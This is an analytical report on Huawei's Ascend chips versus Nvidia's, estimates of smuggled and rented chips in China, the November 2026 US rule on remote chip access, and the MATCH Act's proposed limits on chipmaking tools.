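Huawei makes up for slower chips by joining more of them into a single system. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while the usual Nvidia system connects 72 processors in one rack. The Huawei system can perform about 300 petaflops at 16-bit precision (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), compared with about 160 for 72 Nvidia B200s.

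Tom's Hardware reports that the Huawei system draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia one. It does less than twice the work, so each calculation takes about twice as much electricity. This is less of a drawback in China than it would be in a country short of power, because Chinese companies can buy more electricity more easily than better chips. CFR says China generates at least as much electricity as the United States.

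A newer system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets that fill 1,000 square metres. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of an Nvidia system planned for 2026. It also has 114 times as many chips, so by Huawei's own comparison one Nvidia chip does the work of 17 Ascends. (Xu gave the ratio as 56.8 to 1, but Nvidia's product name at the time counted two dies in each chip.)

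Larger systems are harder to network. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every processor can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei can't do that for thousands of chips, so data travelling between distant chips passes through several shared links, which may be congested. Programmers have to keep the heaviest traffic among neighbouring chips. Mixture-of-experts models, which nearly all leading Chinese labs build, suit this arrangement fairly well because engineers can spread a model's many small subnetworks over many chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well its largest systems work in practice.

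These systems also use up scarce chips. If Huawei makes 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, they will fill only 39 full-sized SuperPoDs.

### Software

Software platforms such as CUDA and Huawei's CANN divide a model among chips and keep each chip supplied with data. This software can matter as much as the hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one model-serving program and 9,228 with another.

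Huawei released the first version of CANN, its software for Ascend chips, in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C delivers about 60% of the performance of an H100, although its rated total processing performance (TPP) is 81% as high. Relative to the H100, the 910C therefore performs about a quarter less well in use than its rating implies, probably in part because of CANN.

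Huawei has tried to make switching easier. It promised to publish most of CANN's code by the end of 2025, and the 950 can run programs written in CUDA's style. Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, says the software barrier is considerably lower than it was 18 months ago. DeepSeek recently released tools to help other developers use Ascend.

If the cutoff sped up anything besides orders, it was probably Huawei's work to improve Ascend. Each lab that moves to Ascend finds faults for Huawei to fix, which makes the next lab's move easier, and this work depends less on scarce memory than production does. But it began while Chinese companies could still buy the H20. Xu said Huawei's engineers were already working from January to the end of April 2025 to make the 910B and 910C fast enough for the users DeepSeek-R1 had attracted.

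### Training and serving on Ascend

Serving a finished model is easier than training one. A company can divide users among many separate groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep running. A large training run needs thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks, so one unreliable part can delay all the others.

DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It then went back to Nvidia chips.

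DeepSeek uses Ascend chips to serve V4. Jordamøn reports that the 950PR supports this work, and there is public evidence that it can. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that DeepSeek published V4-Pro's parameters and that vLLM Ascend, an open-source project, lists support for the model on several Huawei systems. None of this shows which chips DeepSeek used to train V4.

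The company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, again to run its models. That would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The installation would have about 40 times the processing power of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3.

Some press reports said Z.ai trained GLM-5, which it released in early 2026, entirely on Ascend chips. If that is correct, it would be an important exception, because reports from September still describe Nvidia as the normal choice for training. The Straits Times says leading labs such as DeepSeek train largely on Nvidia chips, then use more domestic chips to run the models. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) also say that training in China often relies on American chips.

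Using Ascend chips to answer users' questions still helps Chinese labs train better models. Each Ascend frees an Nvidia chip for training or experiments, if the lab had been using Nvidia chips to answer questions as well.

### Causes older than the H20 cutoff

Huawei launched its first Ascend chip in 2018, before the United States put the company on the Entity List. US sanctions in 2019 and 2020 cut Huawei off from TSMC, which had made the original Ascend 910. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's response to the controls as a whole-of-nation effort to become independent of Western chip technology.

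Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* notes that China's leaders identified advanced semiconductors as a strategic weakness over a decade ago, and argues that they want both to buy American chips and to build their own. In May 2024, while Nvidia was selling the H20 freely, China launched its third national semiconductor fund, worth $47.5 billion. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in early 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028.

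Beijing then helped create demand for Ascend chips. It warned companies against buying Nvidia's chips and, in January 2026, told customs officers to block the H200. Shanghai and other cities began requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from domestic suppliers. A data centre under such a rule would order Ascends regardless of what Washington allowed Nvidia to sell.

However, the cutoff and Beijing's campaign are partly linked. ServerNews reports that the H20 ban worried Chinese officials and led them to start encouraging companies to switch. Huawei's Xu also cited supply as a reason to switch, saying that Chinese chips are slower than imported ones but buyers can be sure of getting them. The cutoff probably brought forward a shift in orders that China's government had wanted for years. There is much less reason to credit it with the growth in production, since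 the factories, the fund and the stockpiles all came first.

The H20 cutoff gave Huawei customers, while the controls on chipmaking tools and memory limited how many of them it could supply. Soon after the cutoff, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a Washington think tank, argued that broad restrictions were hastening China's rise. But it supported the controls on advanced chipmaking tools and said they would slow China more effectively than bans on selling chips.

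### Whether Huawei can catch up

CFR argued in December 2025 that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia and that its weakness showed the controls were working. To allow for error, CFR also considered what it called a very aggressive assumption, that Huawei would make 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei would still produce only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

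The assumption about Huawei's 2025 output now looks realistic, since it equals Epoch AI's estimate of what the company actually made. CFR's main forecast assumed half as much, but its conclusion still holds because Nvidia is so far ahead. Epoch AI also puts Huawei's output below 4% of Nvidia's in 2026. Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory, it expects Huawei to produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia should produce in 2028.

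CFR also misjudged China's refusal of the H20, which it thought was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. When the United States offered the H200, China refused that too.

A better objection is that Chinese labs need only enough chips for their own work, so Huawei doesn't have to match Nvidia, which supplies most of the world. Huawei is expected to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, nearly as many as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Other Chinese designers add to that supply, although CFR estimated that Cambricon's planned output would be only about 12% of Huawei's.

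Processing speed also understates how useful the chips are for serving models, because serving often depends more on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, while the Nvidia chip offers more than three times as much processing speed. Huawei's 60% price rise may have made its chips less competitive on bandwidth per dollar. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst quoted by Tao, expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last for some time, but thinks China could do as well or better at making AI cheap and widely available.

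CFR argues that demand for computing power is growing faster than Huawei can add it. Huawei's output rose by about 55% from 2025 to 2026, while the computing power used for a leading training run has been growing more than fourfold a year. If both trends continue, Ascend chips will let Chinese companies serve many more users but won't give their labs enough computing power for the largest training runs. The labs will still want Nvidia chips for those runs, including chips they can't legally import.

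## Smuggled chips, rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Chinese labs use many Nvidia chips that were never licensed for sale to China. Smugglers bring some into the country, which breaks American law. Chinese companies also rent remote access to chips in foreign data centres. This was generally legal until 19 November 2026, when an American rule began requiring a licence for most large-scale renting. Within days, the rule had disrupted data centre projects across South-East Asia.

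### China's compute by source

The table shows ChinaTalk's and IFP's estimates of how much of China's compute comes from each source. Figures are in H100-equivalents, with shares of the total in brackets.

| Source | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | IFP, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China or legally imported | 1.36m (49%) | 2.5m (54%) |
| Smuggled | 452,000 (16%) | 1.0m (22%) |
| Rented abroad | about 980,000 (35%) | 1.1m (24%) |
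| Total | 2.8m | 4.6m |

ChinaTalk calculated its figure for renting by subtracting the other sources from its total. IFP's shares come from *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), a Korean news article that cites the Wall Street Journal. The article gives each share as a single number, but other estimates of smuggling and renting have such wide ranges that a difference of two percentage points between the shares means very little.

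Before the rule, IFP expected China to depend increasingly on rented chips. It forecast that rented compute would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, making up over 40% of the growth in China's compute that year. According to ServerNews, IFP expected about 65% of China's compute in 2027 to come from American-designed chips.

Rented chips probably matter more for the best models than these shares suggest. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of conversations at a large AI conference in Shanghai, reports that frontier training still relies mostly on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which Chinese labs access through partners abroad. Engineers at the conference described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind.

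### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about as much compute as the American lab xAI had at the time. It is also a third of China's total compute by Epoch AI's count. That share is higher than IFP's 22%, mainly because Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of the total.

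Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first starts with chips that went missing on their way to lawful buyers. Court documents and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe a dozen cases, totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites.

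Epoch AI reduced the total because courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. It then raised the total to 530,000 to account for undiscovered cases, assuming that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of smuggled chips. That assumption is a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

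The second estimate is based on sellers in China, where trading in these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors in 2024, 38 to 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. After adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, it arrived at 700,000. The combined figure gives more weight to the first estimate but is still closer to the second, because both simulations produced some very high results that raise the average.

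Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, so the known cases could be most of the trade or a small part of it.

The computing power of smuggled chips seems to have tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by only two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from smugglers switching to faster Blackwell chips.

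Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. But the estimates are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk based its figure on the CNAS one and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its count of vendors. The evidence is also thin. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it described the sellers' stock figures as patchy and probably unreliable.

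Customs records provide more independent evidence. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole difference were AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, over a quarter of Epoch AI's total.

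*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), makes the stronger claim that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so that would be about a million H100s, in line with IFP's figure for 2026. One of the article's main pieces of evidence is that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does.

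Much of that mismatch has an innocent explanation. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent first, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. These prices are good evidence of a large trade in AI servers, but much weaker evidence of how many chips China has received in total.

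### How much China rents

The amount of rented compute is even harder to estimate, because cloud companies don't publish their Chinese customers' usage. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates a range, starting with the about 16 million H100-equivalents that the main American cloud companies control and allowing for what American labs rent. It concludes that Chinese companies could be using from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents.

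The upper limit is nearly twice IFP's estimate of China's total available compute, so it is best read as a ceiling. The lower limit is not far below the ChinaTalk and IFP figures, but those could easily be off by several hundred thousand chips either way. The missing usage data would settle the question.

### Why renting was lawful

American export law mainly covers the movement of goods, software and technology. When an engineer in Beijing uses a chip in a Malaysian data centre, the chip stays in Malaysia and only the results of its calculations go to China. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014.

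A Malaysian company could buy Nvidia chips that Nvidia could not sell to Alibaba, and then rent them to Alibaba. The company still had to check its customers against sanctions lists and avoid prohibited uses, such as weapons work. But an ordinary Chinese AI lab could legally rent chips that it could not legally import.

This arrangement made more sense in 2009, when few people thought of rented computing as a strategic resource. Once Washington aimed to limit China's AI compute, it was hard to justify blocking a company from getting a chip in Shanghai while letting it use the same chip in Johor. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, May 2026) argued that a government trying to keep frontier AI from China would eventually have to restrict cloud access in some way.

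The success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July made the question more urgent. By August, a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia also acted before the rule came out. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company had set its cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese business.

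### How the rule came about

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, which US officials were investigating for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group, reports emerged in November that the Commerce Department had paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Jensen Huang lost his post at Nvidia for 11 days, and the administration came under pressure to show that it was enforcing its controls. On 23 November, BIS added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities to the Entity List.

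BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which is very unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule. The scandal explains the rule's timing better than its content, since officials had been studying Chinese renting of chips since the summer.

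### Who now needs a licence

The rule controls the chips rather than banning rental itself. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The requirement applies worldwide and covers firms headquartered in Macau or in any country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. A Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent is Chinese.

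Significant compute means more than 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has 15,824 points, so the limit is about 758 of them:

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758

It takes only 333 B200s or 222 B300s to reach the same total. Three full Nvidia racks of 72 B300s each would come to 11.7 million points, just under the limit.

The limit is low compared with the largest training runs. A lab within it could not train a leading model of 2026, but it could train one like DeepSeek's V3, which was near the frontier at the end of 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster 2.7 times the limit. With the 758 chips of the same speed that the limit allows, the run would have taken about five months instead of two.

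Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer's work over several buildings. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that BIS counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share work and data as one system. The requirement also applies when an operator starts serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived, even if the operator had no part in the original sale.

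The second main part of the rule targets smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters don't need a licence for their own operations there if the exporter files regular reports. Microsoft can therefore keep supplying its Malaysian data centres, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply.

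BIS also tightened the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make before they treat a designer's chip as uncontrolled. In the same document, it formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme issued in the last days of the Biden administration that BIS had already said it would not enforce.

Data centres that were serving large Chinese customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January and could then revise the rule. Some shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive.

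### Exceptions and gaps

The rule exempts recommendation systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. The exemption matters most to companies such as ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on these systems. But recommendation systems can run on the same chips as chatbots, and an outsider can't easily tell which one a rented chip is running. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how much compute companies build up and what they do with it. An inspector can count chips in a warehouse, but to monitor their use, the inspector needs reliable information from the operator for as long as the chips work.

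A company could also get around the limit by staying below it at each of many unconnected sites, but this would work poorly. The sites would be suitable for answering users' questions but of little use for a large training run. Replacing the million H100-equivalents that IFP thinks Chinese companies rent would also take more than 1,300 of them.

A larger gap is in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre there and use it from China. The new requirement applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover chips that stay in the country.

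The rule also acts less directly on chips already in place. Operators who continue without a licence risk "future export restrictions", which would cut them off from new American chips. That is a serious threat to a cloud company that plans to grow, but less so to one that intends to run its current chips until they wear out. Morrison Foerster also considers the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge.

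The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, is meant to deal with this weakness. It would amend the 2018 export control law so that BIS could regulate remote access to a controlled chip as it regulates exports of the chip. BIS's authority would no longer depend on a past or future shipment, and it could restrict foreign customers' use of chips inside the United States. The Act itself would not limit remote access, so its effect would depend on the rules BIS wrote. In early December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation.

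How BIS handles licence applications may matter more than any of these gaps. Rhodium Group describes a scenario in which President Trump makes a deal with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips from the large American cloud providers. The rule would then move Chinese customers from Malaysian and Singaporean companies to American ones without greatly reducing their compute.

### The first effects

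Nvidia reacted immediately by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report that 정 cites. Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Nanos and colleagues add that data centre owners with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have frozen loans for related projects.

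DAMAC, an Emirati company that had reportedly supplied Nvidia computing capacity to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. The rule will also hurt businesses with no Chinese customers, because a Malaysian company now needs a licence whoever its tenants are.

Reuters reported that the Chinese lab Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but ran into trouble developing it. Moonshot, another Chinese lab, expects that losing its foreign compute would lengthen the time between its main models from six months to more than a year, because Chinese chips could not make up the difference.

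It is too early to blame the rule alone for Z.ai's delay. Existing providers can keep serving Chinese customers until February, and most of the training for a model due in November would have happened before the rule existed. Nvidia's quota and cloud companies' caution may have reduced supply earlier. The delay may also have causes unrelated to chips.

The rule also can't explain the wider gap on the Artificial Analysis index. The best American models were already extending their lead in late October and early November, and the Chinese models they were compared with had finished training by then. Any effect of the rule on rankings should appear in 2027.

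### Forecasts for 2027

Bloomberg Intelligence, which measured a record-low gap in June, expects the gap to widen in 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months and lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

Nine months would be a modest change from the 6.5 months at which IFP put the lag in October. It is also close to what the simple formula used earlier for compute and lag implies. If China lost all its rented compute, about 24% of the total, and nothing else changed, its models would eventually fall a little over two months further behind:

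ln(1 / 0.76) / ln 4.2 ≈ 0.19 years

Losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the total to about five months. The effect could be smaller if labs protect their main training runs, or larger if Chinese labs do most of their frontier training on rented Blackwells, as the Asia Society's account suggests. The crackdown on distillation may also slow Chinese labs, which would make it hard to tell how much of any slowdown came from losing the chips.

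Chinese commentators expect the rule to speed up the move to domestic chips, much as Jensen Huang has argued in Washington. Huawei won many customers after the H20 cutoff, which gives this view some support.

But Huawei's expected 2026 output is smaller than the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent, and Huawei's chips already have buyers. A lab that leaves Nvidia because of the rule is therefore likely to have less compute for the next year or two.

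Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much the result depends on Chinese factories. Its note projects how many times as much compute the United States would have as Chinese companies in 2030:

| | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal that allows renting from American clouds | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If the Chinese commentators are right that Chinese chipmaking grows quickly only because of strict enforcement, the American lead in these projections would be 5 to 1 in 2030, the same as under a deal with slow growth. Strict enforcement could look worse after 2030, because China would have a stronger chip industry than under a deal. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome lies between the two policies, with Washington unwilling to commit to either.

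### What progress on leaked chips shows

If nearly half of China's compute comes from smuggled or rented American chips, the small gap between the two countries' models is poor evidence of what Chinese labs could do without those chips. The labs trained Kimi K3 and its rivals under controls that still let them use a great deal of American compute. Their success is evidence of how well the United States designed and enforced its rules, but only indirect evidence of what complete controls would achieve.

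Smuggling and renting also exposed different weaknesses in the controls. Smugglers broke existing rules, so stopping them depends on inspectors, investigations and the cooperation of other governments. Until November 2026, the United States chose not to restrict renting, so chips rented before then aren't evidence that controls can't be enforced.

Critics reasonably reply that governments should judge a policy by how it works in practice. Smuggling tripled in 2025 even though the penalties were severe and the controls well known. If some smuggling will always evade enforcement, the controls will never be fully enforced, and the benefits of full enforcement can't justify the real costs to Nvidia and to countries such as Malaysia.

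The strength of this reply depends on how hard Washington had tried to enforce the controls. The United States had eight export control officers stationed abroad in 2025. 정 reports that it plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and, if Congress provides the money, 65 by the end of 2027. Eight people could not have watched a trade worth billions of dollars, so the smuggling of those years doesn't show that a larger effort would fail. Even 65 officers might not be enough, though, particularly since higher prices in China would reward anyone who still got chips through.

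Export controls raise the price of chips in China even when smugglers get around them. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and Downing reports that a rack of B300s reached $2.8 million on the black market in November. At twice the manufacturer's price, a lab gets half as many chips for its money. Chinese labs have therefore achieved their results so far while American chips were expensive and hard to obtain reliably, but still available to those who could pay.

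## The MATCH Act: which chipmaking tools it would ban

Chinese companies get foreign-made chips through licensed sales, smuggling and renting. Controls on chipmaking tools limit what Chinese factories can make. Tool controls take effect more slowly than chip controls, but their effect lasts longer because each machine China fails to get would have produced chips for many years.

The MATCH Act would tighten the controls on chipmaking tools. It would stop almost anyone in China from buying the machines that are hardest to replace, and it would cut leading Chinese chipmakers off from a much longer list of goods, including spare parts. As of 8 December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill, and it was uncertain whether it would do so before the new year.

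### What an immersion machine can print

The most important machines in the bill are immersion DUV scanners, which print chip patterns with deep ultraviolet light. A scanner shines the light through a mask that carries the pattern of one layer. A lens shrinks the image and projects it onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. Chemicals then remove part of the film, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the material underneath. A chip has dozens of layers, so a wafer goes through this process many times.

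The finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure depends on three numbers:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

For evenly spaced lines, the half-pitch is the width of one line. The wavelength is 193 nanometres (nm). The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. It can't exceed 1 in air, but a film of water between the lens and the wafer raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the design of the mask and the quality of the film. Engineers can't get it below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.28 is a good result in a factory. That gives

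0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

The best scanners that don't use water have an aperture of about 0.93 and can't print lines finer than 58 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nm and print much finer lines, but the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China.

SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend dies with a 7-nanometre-class process. The finest wiring in chips of that class has a half-pitch of about 20 nm, half the smallest that an immersion scanner can print in one exposure. A factory can make wiring this fine by printing every second line, etching those, and then printing the rest in the gaps. It can also coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and remove the line, which leaves two narrow lines where there was one. The second method relies on deposition machines, which lay down thin films, and on etching machines, so controls on those tools also limit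 how fine a pattern a Chinese factory can make.

The extra steps slow production and ruin more chips. A layer that needs three exposures takes about three times as much scanner time as a layer that needs one, so a factory with a fixed number of scanners makes fewer advanced wafers than simple ones. If each extra exposure ruined 1% of the chips, 30 extra exposures would leave only 74% of them working.

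### The gaps in the present controls

An immersion scanner can print the finest wiring of a 28-nanometre chip, an older type common in cars and appliances, in one exposure, and it can make AI chips by using several. Current US rules depend heavily on which factory will use a machine and what that factory makes, so a company can order a scanner for an old production line and later use it for advanced chips. The bill's Senate sponsors also complain that Chinese buyers get around these restrictions through subsidiaries and front companies (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026).

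The rules also distinguish immersion scanners by their overlay, which is how accurately they place one layer on top of another. Good overlay is essential for printing lines in the gaps between earlier lines. A less accurate scanner can still make advanced chips, but with more failures.

The sponsors also complain that allied companies sell and service machines in China that American companies may not. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who endorsed the bill, says China has used such gaps to buy "hundreds of billions of dollars' worth" of advanced tools. According to McGuire, chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China, Japan's second largest and America's third largest. Those figures show how much China buys, but most of the machines would have been bought legally, and many make ordinary chips.

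The bill's supporters also want to stop some of that ordinary production. Its House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, warns that older Chinese chips are now common in American weapons and infrastructure (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026).

### What the bill would ban

Republican Michael Baumgartner introduced H.R. 8170 on 2 April with five other Republicans and five Democrats. The bill, titled the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), contains two separate bans.

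The first covers "chokepoint" tools anywhere in China, or in a few other countries such as Russia and Iran. These are machines and components that no such country makes in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Officials would draw up the list each year, but it would have to include all immersion DUV scanners, whatever their overlay. The introduced text also named three other kinds of machine:

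- **Cryogenic etching tools**, which cut at very low temperatures. Makers of flash memory use them to drill deep, narrow holes through hundreds of layers.
- **Through-silicon via tools**, which make vertical connections through a die. High-bandwidth memory needs these connections because its dies are stacked on top of one another.
- **Cobalt deposition tools**, which lay down the metal for some of the finest wiring in advanced chips.

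A foreign-owned factory could still get chokepoint tools, but only if it already existed when the bill became law and its owner had no Chinese parent company. A South Korean company could therefore keep equipping its existing factory in China but not a new one.

The second ban, which covers facilities, would stop exports of every item subject to US export rules, including ordinary tools and parts, to any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. It would also cover all Chinese makers of chipmaking tools and all factories of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, even those that make only older chips.

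The introduced version also covered any company with a joint venture or research agreement with one of these firms. This clause had no geographical limit, so read literally, it could have cut off supplies to a factory in Europe because the factory's owner had a research agreement with Hua Hong.

The bill's text names only immersion machines, so ASML could probably still sell an older DUV scanner that doesn't use water to a Chinese company that makes simple chips and has no connection with the covered firms. Some descriptions of the bill are too broad. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that it would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China, and Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes a country-wide ban on DUV systems.

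A JPMorgan forecast is consistent with this narrower reading. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that the bank expects the bill to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, while China now provides about 20% of the company's revenue. If China's share would otherwise stay the same, the forecast implies that ASML would keep roughly half its Chinese business.

### The House and Senate versions

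Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced their version on the same day as Baumgartner. They introduced it on 13 April as S. 4281, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee then replaced Baumgartner's original text with a milder one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The Senate column below follows the sponsors' description of their bill.

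| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill | House substitute, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint tools | Immersion DUV and three other kinds by name, plus listed items | Immersion DUV given as an example | Listed items, including immersion DUV |
| Chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | The same five | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Sales | Policy of denial | Prohibited | Presumption of denial |
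| Servicing | Policy of denial | Prohibited | Licence required |
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | Waiver available | 60 days |
| Expiry | After 5 years | – | After 5 years |

The waiver in both House texts could only postpone the deadline for allies to adopt matching controls, not exempt a company or a machine. Officials could use it once, and only if an allied government was already taking concrete steps to adopt its own controls.

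An unsigned explainer, *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, counts five Chinese companies named in the Senate version and 15 in the House version. The longer list comes from an opening statement of Congress's views, which has no legal force. Most of the ten additional companies are toolmakers, and the House text covers Chinese toolmakers in general anyway.

The substitute's shorter list of chipmakers matters more. It no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, though any of their Chinese factories that make advanced chips would still be covered. A Hua Hong factory that makes only older chips might no longer fall under the second ban. For SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, the substitute adds a condition that certain American controls must already have applied on 1 January 2026. It is unclear whether those controls must have applied to the company or to each factory. If they must have applied to each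 factory, the substitute would leave open part of the gap the bill is meant to close.

### The amendment on cryogenic etching

After complaints from the industry, the committee's text also dropped the country-wide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which are made by the American company Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* quotes an expert who called the early April version a "runaway train".

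Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* describes the change as somewhat cosmetic, because existing rules already keep these tools from Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The change may affect factories that use older processes, because those rules don't cover all of them. But the most obvious Chinese customer is YMTC, the country's leading maker of flash memory, and the substitute would restrict sales to it separately.

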